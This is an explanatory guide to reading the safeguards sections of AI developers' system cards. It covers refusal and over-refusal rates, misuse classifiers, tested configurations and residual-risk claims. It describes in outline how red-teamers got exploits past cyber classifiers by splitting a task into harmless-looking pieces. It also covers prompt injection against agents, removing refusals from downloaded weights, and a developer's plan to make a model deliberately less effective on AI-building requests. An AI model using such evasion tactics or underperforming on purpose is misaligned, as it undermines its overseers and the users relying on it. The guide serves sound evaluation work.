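# Safeguards sections in frontier model system cards: how to read their refusal tests, misuse classifiers and risk claims

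## What a safeguards section is and the protections it describes

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the tests it ran, the risks it found and the protections it put in place. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop people from using the model for harm. The card usually includes a safeguards section, often spread across several headings, that covers misuse. It describes how the model responds to requests for harmful help, what automated filters surround it, how well the protections hold when people try to defeat them, and how much risk the developer believes is left.

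Developers write these documents about their own products. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the tests in-house and engaged outside evaluators for some. It publishes a card with each model release. On a separate schedule, it issues a risk report covering all of its models. Each card explains how the new model changes the assessment in the latest report, so readers need both documents for the full case. OpenAI likewise published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists addenda and updates to existing cards.

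Customers use the cards to choose a model and learn what it will decline to do. Regulators can read them too, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these public documents from the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union require. Independent commentators often read the cards most closely. Two days after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's November card chapter by chapter in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and accepted the company's judgement on biological weapons but disputed its judgement on automated research.

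Close reading of a system card can lead to changes in the product. In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* drew attention to a passage in the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 describing Anthropic's plan to make the model less effective on requests aimed at building advanced language models. The passage was on page 13, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, and one AI researcher called the plan "appalling". Anthropic later revised the card to describe a different safeguard, which passes such requests to another of its models.

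### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of a much shorter format. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. The proposal was a response to unequal error rates in systems such as commercial face analysis, which had failed more often on darker-skinned women. Those failures came to light only after companies had put the systems into use. A model card would state what the model was for, how its developers had evaluated it, and how its performance differed between groups of people. The paper included example cards for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

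The proposal included an entry for out-of-scope uses, which Mitchell and colleagues compared to the warning labels on food and toys. Such a label helps people who might pick the wrong tool by mistake, but it does little to stop someone who wants to cause harm. Deliberate misuse became a much larger concern once one model could write letters, chemistry notes and computer code. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic now uses the same name for its own documents.

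By 2026 the cards were as long as books. The contents list for Fable 5.1 runs to page 210, and the "Safeguards and harmlessness" chapter takes up 18 of those pages. Across the industry, however, length is a poor guide to coverage. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found technical categories in more than 90% of 100 model cards, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Mitchell and colleagues suggested in 2018 that each card name the model's developer, partly so that readers could infer possible conflicts of interest, and this is still good advice.

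### Harmful, sensitive and dual-use requests

Suppose someone asks a model to write a program that locks every file on a hospital's computers until the hospital pays. The developer wants a refusal, meaning a response in which the model declines all or part of the request.

Suppose a patient pastes in blood test results and asks what they mean. The subject is sensitive but the request is harmless, and a model that declines it commits an over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the developer's own policy allows. Filters also block permitted requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists interpreting lab results among the everyday questions that should trigger the company's biology filters far less often after an August update.

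A third person asks the model to search a piece of software for security flaws. This request is dual-use, because the software's owner could use the answer to fix the flaws and an intruder could use it to break in. Anthropic lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders usually have. Its filters block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form, because attackers more commonly work from those. The company acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary, but it blocks their requests too.

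That line is a policy choice, and another developer could reasonably put it elsewhere. A score for "safe" behaviour measures how closely a model follows its own developer's policy, which a reader may disagree with.

Many good responses fall between full help and a flat refusal. A model might decline to write the file-locking program but explain how a hospital can protect its backups. A response that helps as far as it can while leaving out the disallowed part is called a safe completion. OpenAI also uses that phrase for its main metric, the share of responses and actions that its safety policies do not disallow. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answered without facilitating the harm. Neither metric measures how often the model refuses.

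### One harmful request, layer by layer

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their protections as layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, automated classifiers, and later work to detect and disrupt misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* starts earlier, with writing policy. The request for the file-locking program, sent from an ordinary account, shows what each layer does.

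The usage policy is the developer's published list of prohibited uses and conditions. It does not block anything by itself and will not deter a criminal, but it guides what the model learns to decline, what the filters are built to detect and what testers count as a failure. An error in the policy can therefore affect all three. If the policy permits a dangerous kind of help, a model and a filter that both follow the policy perfectly will allow that help.

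The next protection is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to recognise prohibited requests and decline them. This behaviour is part of the model itself, so it is present wherever the model is used. The model will usually refuse a plainly worded request for the file-locking program, but it may comply with a disguised one. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that it is trained or filtered not to give, and a universal jailbreak is one that works across many requests. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. These prompts were attacks, so the failure rate on ordinary traffic would be very different.

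The system prompt is a set of instructions that a product's operator places before each conversation. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, it includes safety instructions. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt and 99.53% with the claude.ai prompt. A business that connects its own software to the model through the API, the interface for programmers, does not get the claude.ai prompt by default. A system prompt also works only if the model follows it, so a strong jailbreak may defeat the prompt and the refusal training together.

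Misuse classifiers are separate automated checks on requests, responses or the model's internal activity, and they can block an answer. They are useful because they do not rely on the main model's judgement. Someone who has persuaded the model to write the file-locking program still has to get the exchange past the classifier. To detect cyber misuse, Anthropic runs a quick first check on all Fable 5.1 traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second model for closer review.

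On most interfaces, the system passes a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This is called a fallback. Opus 4.8 then answers or refuses based on its own refusal training. Anthropic concludes from this that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This conclusion is about the risk Fable 5.1 adds beyond that of Opus 4.8, and it holds only while the classifiers catch the requests that matter.

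Classifiers flag some harmless cases, called false positives, and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic said in its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both false alarms and justified flags, so it is not a false positive rate. Missed cases lower a classifier's recall, which is the share of harmful cases it flags.

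Recall is hardest to keep high when no single message looks harmful. Anthropic hired a firm called Trajectory Labs to red-team Fable 5.1's safeguards, which means deliberately trying to defeat them. The testers spent about 74 hours on this. When they stated their objective, the safeguards blocked them. In ten sessions they split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 answered without being told the target or the overall goal. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw, but in each case a second, weaker model had to supply the critical steps. Someone seeking the file-locking program could likewise ask for an encryption routine on Monday and a tool for copying files on Tuesday.

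Account enforcement acts on the person sending the messages. Under its Usage Policy, Anthropic may warn a suspected violator, slow down or limit the account, or close it. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and it has widened the context it monitors for high-risk users. This layer has the best chance of catching a request split into pieces, because someone who views the pieces together may see a pattern. By then, however, the model may have given several useful answers. Enforcement also depends on linking conversations to one person, which is harder if that person spreads the work over several accounts or several companies' models.

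Unlike the other protections, trusted access gives vetted users a version of the model with fewer restrictions, so that the developer can keep strict filters for the public without shutting out every security researcher and biologist. Fable and Mythos, for example, share one underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos through separate programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. OpenAI's equivalent for cyber defence is Daybreak Blue. Vetting should keep out someone who wants to extort a hospital, but it offers less protection against an approved user with bad intentions or a thief who has stolen an approved user's login.

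### What the reader has to decide

Because the layers work together, a result for one of them can look much better or worse than the protection users get. Anthropic ran the harmful-request tests in its safeguards chapter without the production classifiers. OpenAI likewise attacked Astra directly in its jailbreak tests and notes that these tests measure only one layer. This approach is sound because a strong filter can hide weaknesses in the model. Developers also keep an internal helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the dangerous task.

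So the reader first needs to know the configuration the developer tested, including the model version, the system prompt, whether the classifiers were on, and the type of user access. A poor score for the model on its own may matter little on claude.ai but a good deal to a business using the API. A good score for Fable with its filters on is no evidence about Mythos.

The meaning of a score also depends on the quality of the test. A score of 99% means little if the requests were easy or if the grader (the model or person that decides whether a response passes) missed responses that gave partial help, while 90% may be impressive against attackers who had weeks to prepare.

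Developers must finally decide whether the evidence supports release. That decision depends on residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and developers state their conclusions about it in words. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". Each company had to decide how much risk was acceptable, which cannot be determined from a refusal rate. An outside reader can still check whether the tests covered the relevant harms and the version on sale, and whether the results were strong enough to justify the conclusion.

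## Finding the relevant parts of a card and which version was tested

The misuse results in a system card are usually in several places. For Fable 5.1, they are mainly in three chapters. Chapter 3, on cyber, contains the classifier results and the tests in which people and programs tried to get past the cyber safeguards. Chapter 4, "Safeguards and harmlessness", covers harmful and harmless requests, long conversations, child safety and mental health, but not the classifier results. Chapter 5 covers agents, which are models that use tools and act on a computer for the user. The evidence on chemical and biological weapons is in chapter 2, with Anthropic's other assessments of catastrophic risk.

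The November card for Fable 5.2 follows the same order, according to Mowshowitz's chapter-by-chapter review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the risk report to read with the Fable 5.1 card. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, about seven weeks before the card.

OpenAI reports Astra's refusal tests under "Model Safety" and its jailbreak tests under "Robustness". Safeguards against the most severe harms come under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy that sets danger thresholds for what its models can do. On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card covering the related models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

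Google's cards are much shorter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has a section on content safety and a table on severe risks, with a link to a separate Frontier Safety Framework report. It refers readers to the card for the previous model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, for its safety policies and approach to testing, so readers need three documents to judge this one model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the company's cards and when each was last updated, including a card for the newer Gemini 4 Argon dated 13 October.

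xAI, which makes the Grok models, puts its misuse results under the heading of malicious use. Since the headings vary so much, it is often quicker to search a card for words such as "refusal", "jailbreak", "classifier" and "red team".

### What three developers report

The table compares cards that the three developers published in August and September 2026. "Missing" means the card itself has no such result, though a linked document may have one.

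| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Overall rate, with separate rates for some subjects | Rates on difficult requests based on real use | Change from the previous model only |
| Over-refusal | Overall rate, with separate rates for some subjects | Chart of helpfulness against safety | Change from the previous model only |
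| Long conversations | Rates by type of harm | Tests on self-harm and violence | Missing |
| Classifier performance | Cyber only | Look under the Preparedness Framework | Missing |
| Attack testing | Automated attackers and human testers | Fixed and adaptive jailbreaks | Short summary without figures |
| Outside testers | Several named firms | Gray Swan, a security firm, on attacks against agents | None named |
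| Residual risk | Judgement in words, with more in the risk report | Judgement in words | Verdicts on capability thresholds, with more in the separate report |

Anthropic relies on classifiers to limit both biological and cyber misuse, but its card has no results section for the biology classifiers. Google DeepMind describes its red-teamers as specialists from outside the model development team, but they may still come from inside the company.

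Google's reporting limits readers the most because it gives only changes. The rate at which Gemini 3.7 Flash broke content policies in text rose by 1.17 percentage points, and unjustified refusals rose by 0.84 points. Without a starting level, a reader cannot tell how serious this is. A rise from 1% to 2.17% would more than double the failures, while a rise from 20% to 21.17% would increase them only slightly. Google's staff reviewed the flagged responses by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. This is reassuring, but the level is still unknown. Google also does not state in this card whether any filters were on during the tests.

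### The configurations

A developer can test the same model with almost all safeguards off, all of them on, or something in between. Five configurations recur in the cards.

The helpful-only model has the least protection. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for much of its biological testing, and even this version occasionally refused. High scores in these tests are evidence of what the model could do if misused, but they do not mean that an ordinary user can get the same help.

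The bare API configuration is the finished model, with its refusal training but no system prompt. In the harmlessness tests it also has no classifiers. This setup is mainly used for testing, since businesses that use the API normally write their own system prompt and Anthropic filters their traffic.

Tests of the consumer app add the app's system prompt. The claude.ai figures in the Fable 5.1 card come from tests with a "near-final" version of that prompt, again without the classifiers, so they don't describe the whole product people use.

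In the full production system everything is on, including classifiers, fallback and monitoring. This is the closest match to what the public gets.

Trusted access programmes differ in which safeguards they loosen. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, approved life scientists could use it with looser biology safeguards, but the equivalent programme for cybersecurity was not yet available. Any Claude Enterprise customer could also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws.

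The tested configuration can also depend on the type of user. OpenAI ran its main refusal tests on Astra without the safeguards that surround the model, but when it tested how Astra treats under-18s, it had the protections for that age group in place.

### One model with two names

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. A test result for the bare model therefore applies to both, whichever name the card uses.

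The model names change meaning within the card. In the cyber chapter, Anthropic uses "Fable 5.1" for the model with its cyber classifiers on and "Mythos 5.1" for the model with its safeguards off. In the harmlessness chapter, the names are interchangeable unless Anthropic distinguishes them, in which case "Mythos" means the API without a system prompt and "Fable" means claude.ai with one. Neither name implies that classifiers were on in that chapter.

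Anthropic does not always follow its own rule. The main table of harmful requests has a single row, labelled Fable 5.1, for both the API and claude.ai. In the chapter on agents, a score labelled Mythos 5.1 comes from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, with that tool's system prompt. The column headings and the paragraph above a table are therefore a better guide to which version was tested than the model's name.

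A model described as having "no safeguards" may still refuse requests. Anthropic uses that phrase for Mythos 5.1 in the card's introduction, but in the summary it says that Mythos has "more permissive safeguards". With the production filters off, Mythos 5.1 still refused 90.3% of the malicious requests in the Claude Code test because its refusal training was intact.

### A worked example from the Fable 5.1 card

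The next table goes through the main groups of misuse results in Anthropic's card and gives the configuration for each.

| Results | What was on | What was off |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testing on biological and chemical weapons | Early helpful-only model, web search, research tools | Harmlessness safeguards |
| Cyber capability | Mythos 5.1 through the API | All added safeguards |
| Cyber classifier coverage | Fable 5.1's own classifiers | None stated |
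| Attacks on the cyber safeguards | Fable 5.1 with its safeguards | None stated |
| Harmful requests and long conversations | Refusal training; results with and without the claude.ai prompt | Production classifiers and monitoring |
| Malicious use of Claude Code | Refusal training, coding tools, Claude Code prompt | Other production safeguards |
| Influence campaigns | Helpful-only model on simulated social media | Much of the harmlessness training |
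| Hidden instructions aimed at agents | Fable 5.1 with blocking classifiers and fallback | Specialised filters, in some runs |

Finding out which version was tested can require comparing different parts of a card. Near the start of chapter 2, Anthropic says it ran all the chapter's evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it says the expert testers generally used an earlier, helpful-only version. When a general statement and a specific one conflict like this, the specific one is more likely to be right.

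In the influence-campaign test, Anthropic asked the model to run a campaign on simulated social media to discourage people from voting. The helpful-only version scored 29.5 out of 32. The fully trained version refused to take part, so its result alone would not show that the model has the skill. A reader who missed the words "helpful-only" beside the score might conclude that the public model will run such a campaign for anyone who asks.

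When a test covers the full production system, a different model from the one named may have produced most of the responses behind the score. One example comes from tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. In one set of coding tasks, Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against the system listed as Fable 5.1. But the cyber classifier had flagged so much of the traffic that the older Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. The 9.26% rate fairly describes the system as tested, but it is almost no evidence of how well Fable 5.1 itself resists these attacks.

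Labels can also be wrong. Gray Swan discovered that some tests marked "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had run with thinking on, so the model reasoned at length before it answered. A default setting in the API had changed, and the tests had not set the option explicitly. Anthropic published corrected results in the Fable 5.1 card. Readers would have had little chance of spotting the mistake, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between configurations.

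### Why developers switch the filters off

OpenAI says it runs its refusal tests without system-level safeguards to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour meets its safety bar. A filter could hide a decline in that behaviour. Suppose an old model gives harmful help on 10 of 100 test requests and a filter stops 9 of those responses. Its successor gives harmful help on 20, and a better filter stops 19. In both cases, one harmful response gets through, but the new model gives harmful help twice as often and depends much more heavily on the filter. Testing the model by itself reveals the decline and helps the developer work out whether to fix the training or the filter.

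But this leaves customers without the figure they most need, a score for the product with its safeguards on. The published score for harmful requests probably makes the product look less safe than it is. Anthropic says its production safeguards helped with some of Fable 5.1's weaknesses in long conversations, but doesn't say how much.

For harmless requests, the error is in the opposite direction. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's API test, but the classifiers were off, so that figure excludes anything they would have blocked. Anthropic warns elsewhere in the card that the classifiers will continue to block some benign cyber work. A security company that chose Fable 5.1 because of the 0% could therefore find some of its legitimate work blocked.

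Many businesses will find that no column in the card matches their own set-up. A company that builds a tutoring service on the API has its own system prompt, plus whatever filters Anthropic applies to API traffic. The API column includes neither, and the claude.ai column includes a prompt that the company does not have. Developers who add their own safeguards, as Anthropic encourages where users may be in distress, create another untested configuration. A practical check is to run a sample of realistic requests, including harmless ones, through the finished service before launch.

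Results both with and without a safeguard are more useful, because the difference shows what the safeguard adds. OpenAI tests some difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with and without "safety context", a safeguard that brings together warning signs from several conversations. Anthropic also reports results with and without its prompt-injection filters, but notes that one of the unprotected configurations does not exist in practice, because the product, Claude Cowork, always has those filters on.

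Capability scores may be measured with safeguards on and refusal scores with them off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives capability results with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the agent misuse tests ran without the production safeguards. The model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of those compared, but that rate does not measure how often the protected product would have helped with them. Anyone comparing a capability score with a refusal score should first check that both describe the same system.

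### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it on their own computers. Downloaded copies keep their refusal training but lose the classifiers, account enforcement and monitoring, which run on the developer's servers. Anyone with a copy can write any system prompt and can train the model further to remove its refusals, which produces something close to a helpful-only version. If someone later finds a serious weakness, the developer can publish a better model but cannot recall the copies already in use.

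The same reasoning applies to models meant to stay private. Anthropic lists security against weight theft among its protections against biological misuse. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5.1 would also have Mythos 5.1, without the classifiers used with either model.

A developer can publish a filter for others to run alongside an open model. Google DeepMind lists ShieldGemma, a family of safety classifiers, with its open Gemma models. Meta offers a similar tool, Llama Guard, and in its 2025 card for Llama 4 it told developers that the model was not designed to be used in isolation. These filters help an honest business that wants a safe service, but they don't stop someone who intends harm, because that person will not install them.

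In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested the model both alone and with a filter around it, which it calls a risk control system. It rated the safety of the model alone as moderate and found that the filter improved it considerably. People who use DeepSeek's own service can benefit from the filter, but those who download R1 get only the model. For an open-weight model, the relevant scores are therefore those without any filter, along with results from tests in which someone has deliberately trained the refusals away.

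## Reading the scores for harmful and harmless requests

The simplest test in a safeguards section is the single-turn test. The tester sends the model one request, and a grader decides whether the response is acceptable. Developers repeat this over a large set of requests and report the result as a percentage. That percentage depends on several choices the developer makes.

### How a single-turn test works

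The developer first divides its usage policy into areas. Anthropic used 16 for Fable 5.1, including illegal substances, disordered eating and targeted violence. A harm outside the list cannot affect the score. The list also changes. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added illegal and controlled substances as a new category for that model. If models do worse in a new category than in the old ones, the overall rate will fall even though their behaviour has not changed.

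The developer can write the test prompts or take them from real conversations. Policy experts who write their own can cover every rule, including rules about harms that users rarely ask about, but their requests may be blunter than those of a real user with something to hide. Prompts from real conversations have realistic wording, but they will include few rare topics unless the developer corrects for this.

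Anthropic describes the requests in its harmful set as harmful or clearly in violation of its policy. It also tests borderline requests, where the context is ambiguous, but its two overall rates cover only the harmful set and a harmless set. A model could do well on both and still handle borderline requests badly.

The developer then chooses which languages to test. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, whereas the single-turn test in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) was in English only. The Fable 5.1 test still left out Spanish, Portuguese, German and Japanese, so its score is only indirect evidence of how the model handles requests in those languages.

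The developer runs every prompt through the chosen configuration, and the thinking setting matters. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.45% with standard thinking and 99.06% with extended thinking, and an overall rate of 98.76%, the simple average of the two. A customer who used only one setting needed the figure for that setting. Fable 5.1 always thinks before answering, so its card has one figure per product.

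A grader, often another language model, then reads each response and applies a rule. Under Anthropic's rule for harmful requests, a response fails if it facilitated the harm the user asked for. A flat refusal passes, as does steering the user towards something safe. Graders make mistakes, and the strictness of the rule can affect the score as much as the model's behaviour does.

Finally, the developer counts the passes and divides by the number of responses. Policy areas or languages with more prompts have more influence on a simple average, unless the developer adjusts for the imbalance.

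Anthropic repeats the process with harmless requests in the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. These requests are about sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. The score is the over-refusal rate, the share of these requests that the model declined to engage with.

### Why the two rates belong together

A developer that published only the harmless response rate or only the over-refusal rate could make a bad model look excellent. A model that refuses everything never facilitates harm, so its harmless response rate is a perfect 100%, and only its over-refusal rate, also 100%, shows that it is useless. A model that refuses nothing has a perfect over-refusal rate of 0%, even though it will help almost anyone do almost anything.

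The harmless requests in a refusal test have to cover the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones, or the test will miss some unnecessary refusals. Suppose a model has learned to refuse any request that mentions a drug by name. It will do well on harmful requests about drugs, because most of them name one, but it will also refuse a nurse who asks about a dose and a parent who has found pills in a teenager's bedroom. Harmless requests about cooking or travel would never expose this problem.

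The harmless set can also be more informative when scores on the harmful set are already close to perfect. Claude Opus 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.78% of harmful requests. The review *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* called that test saturated, meaning that scores were too high to distinguish one good model from another, and looked instead at over-refusals, or refusals of harmless requests. The rate was 0.23%, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewer found this acceptable because the model over-refused only on sensitive topics.

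That is fair for most users, but the refusals were mainly on requests about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. A caseworker at an anti-trafficking charity would probably have been refused far more often than 0.23% of the time, or once in every 435 requests.

### The results for Fable 5.1

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67%, against 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, the model Anthropic had released just before it. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 scored higher, with 99.53% against 98.54% for Opus 5.

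All four figures are above 94%, so the differences look small. They are easier to judge as failure rates (100% minus the score). The table shows the failure rates and over-refusal rates for each Claude model in the comparison.

| | Harmful requests failed, API | Harmful requests failed, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
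| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | Not available | 0.03% | Not available |

On 1,000 of these harmful requests, Fable 5.1 would fail about 53 times through the API and Opus 5 about 37 times. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 would fail about 5 times and Opus 5 about 15 times. On this measure, a business that uses the API without writing its own safety instructions has some reason to prefer Opus 5, while someone who uses claude.ai has some reason to prefer Fable 5.1.

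The system prompt cuts Fable 5.1's failures by about 91% and Opus 5's by about 60%. Because the claude.ai column scores each model together with its prompt, readers cannot tell from the card whether Fable 5.1 follows safety instructions more closely or its prompt contains better ones.

The system prompt also increases refusals of harmless requests. Fable 5.1 refused none of these requests in the API test and 0.34% on claude.ai, which is still the lowest rate in its column. The production classifiers, which were off, can block further harmless requests. Every model in the table that is available on claude.ai gave fewer harmful answers and refused more harmless requests with the system prompt.

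The value of this trade-off depends partly on what share of requests are harmful. Suppose people send a million requests on sensitive subjects, 1% of them are harmful, and the test rates hold. Without the prompt, Fable 5.1 would give 533 harmful answers and no needless refusals. With it, Fable 5.1 would give 47 harmful answers and 3,366 needless refusals. The prompt would prevent 486 harmful answers and cause about seven needless refusals for each one.

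The 1% is invented and the test requests are not a sample of real traffic, so these totals are not a forecast. But they show why a change of a few tenths of a percentage point in over-refusal can affect more people than a much larger change in the harmless response rate. Whether the tradeoff is worth making also depends on how much harm the refusals prevent, which the rates don't measure. Annoying seven users is worthwhile if it stops one person from poisoning someone, but not if it only withholds a paragraph available in any public library.

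### Why the score fell

Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API to requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The typical failure was a response framed as harm reduction, the public-health approach of making drug use less dangerous for people who will use drugs anyway. Fable 5.1 would refuse the explicit request, then give closely related practical details. In one case, a user asked what dose of a drug to inject. The model declined to name a dose but gave specific advice on making an injection safer.

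Many drug workers would call that a good answer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively to see a wider range of possible problems, so it counted the answer as a failure. It adds that many of the responses the grader flagged actively discouraged drug use. The 5.33% failure rate gives the same weight to an answer with too much detail about clean needles as to one that helps plan an attack, so it does not mean that Fable 5.1 gave dangerous help with 5.33% of the requests.

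This explanation is plausible, but it only partly accounts for the results. A strict grader can explain why the rates are below 100%, but every model in the table took the same test, so strictness alone cannot explain why Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5. For the explanation to hold, Fable 5.1 must have given the extra detail more often. Harm reduction is also a poor explanation for the failures on targeted violence, which contributed to the gap. Anthropic says that "many" of the failures were mild but does not give a number.

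Readers can still estimate how much the score for illegal substances changed. The gap between the two models is 1.67 percentage points, and illegal substances account for more than half of it. If all 16 areas had equal weight, a 16-point fall in one area would lower the average by one point, so Fable 5.1 would have scored at least 13 points below Opus 5 on illegal substances. This is a rough estimate because Anthropic does not give the weights in its results, but it suggests a marked change in one area rather than a slight decline in all of them.

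Anthropic says it had seen this pattern in releases before Fable 5.1, and that the claude.ai system prompt substantially reduces it. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 also had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, again mainly on requests about illegal substances.

The outside review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* judged the model a little worse on single-turn requests but "basically fine". The figures support that view for someone using claude.ai. A company building an advice service for young people on the bare API should be more careful, because its users are likely to ask about drugs and eating disorders, and Fable 5.1's results got worse on both.

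### From refusal to safe completion

The injection answer also shows why checking whether a model refused is no longer enough. Fable 5.1 refused the user's explicit request, but the grader objected to what it wrote next.

Developers used to train models mainly to choose between helping fully and refusing. In August 2025, OpenAI published a paper on an alternative, safe completions, which it had used to train GPT-5. OpenAI argued that the all-or-nothing choice works well for openly malicious requests but badly for dual-use ones, because the model has to guess the user's intent. A worried parent and a poisoner might use identical words to ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. OpenAI therefore trained the model on the safety of its response instead of on a guess about the user. The model should be as helpful as it can within the limits of the policy. In this example, it can name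 the combinations to avoid and leave out the quantities and method for producing a gas.

Grading has to change along with training. The next table shows how two kinds of grader would treat four possible responses to a request for instructions to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products.

| Response | Grader checks for a refusal | Grader checks the content |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and stops | Pass | Pass |
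| Declines, then explains which products to keep apart | Pass | Pass |
| Declines, then gives quantities and steps | Pass | Fail |
| Does not decline, but only explains which products to keep apart | Fail | Pass |

The two graders give different scores to the last two responses. A grader that checks for a refusal can fail to flag a dangerous answer that begins with an apology and can penalise a useful answer that contains nothing dangerous. Anthropic's harmless response rate and OpenAI's safe completion rate both depend on the content of the response.

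Most people can recognise a refusal, but grading an answer's content is harder. For example, deciding whether a chemistry answer gives general safety advice or usable instructions takes expertise and a detailed policy.

The name "safe completion" can also mislead, because OpenAI's metric counts a flat refusal as one. A model that refuses everything would score 100%. OpenAI therefore also measures helpfulness on legitimate requests and plots the two measures together. It describes Astra's result as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning Astra gained on at least one measure without losing on the other.

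OpenAI's idea of over-refusal is broader than Anthropic's in that it also covers excessive or judgmental caveats. OpenAI says Astra is less likely to add such caveats and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's rate counts only requests the model declined to engage with. Under that rule, a model that gave three paragraphs of warnings before answering every harmless question about alcohol could be tiresome to use and still have an over-refusal rate of 0%.

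Neither approach fully measures whether an answer helps the user. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz makes this complaint about OpenAI's mental health and self-harm tests for an earlier model. He writes that they measure whether the model violated the policy, while he cares most about whether the response helped or harmed the person. For example, a curt refusal with a telephone number might follow the policy but leave a distressed user worse off.

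### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI reports its main safety scores on tests called Production Benchmarks. These are conversations representative of difficult examples from real use of its products ("production"), grouped by type of harm. OpenAI introduced them because models were scoring so well on its older Standard evaluations that there was little room left to measure progress.

OpenAI built the new set around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The scores are lower as a result, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. If Astra failed on 5% of the conversations in some category, that would not mean it fails in 5% of ordinary conversations on that subject.

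So readers cannot tell from the benchmarks how often the product causes harm. They would need a random sample of real conversations, or at least an estimate of how common the difficult cases are. OpenAI says it continues to monitor the same categories after launch, which could provide a rate of harm, but the benchmark table does not include one.

The scores are more useful for comparing models evaluated on the same test. OpenAI reports that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations. OpenAI also cautions against comparing these scores with those in older cards, because its policies, graders and data change.

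Even a comparison on the same test can favour the newer model if the developer chose the test cases from an older model's failures. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of requests, but mostly on different requests. If the developer tests both on the requests that the older model failed, the older model fails every one and the newer model passes nearly all of them. The newer model then looks much safer, although the two fail equally often in general use.

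This example is deliberately extreme. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks before Astra, and the failures they are based on may come from several older models, including some older than GPT-5.6 Sol. That would weaken the effect on the comparison between Sol and Astra. Still, a gain on difficult cases is more trustworthy when the developer also shows a gain on requests it selected without regard to earlier models' performance.

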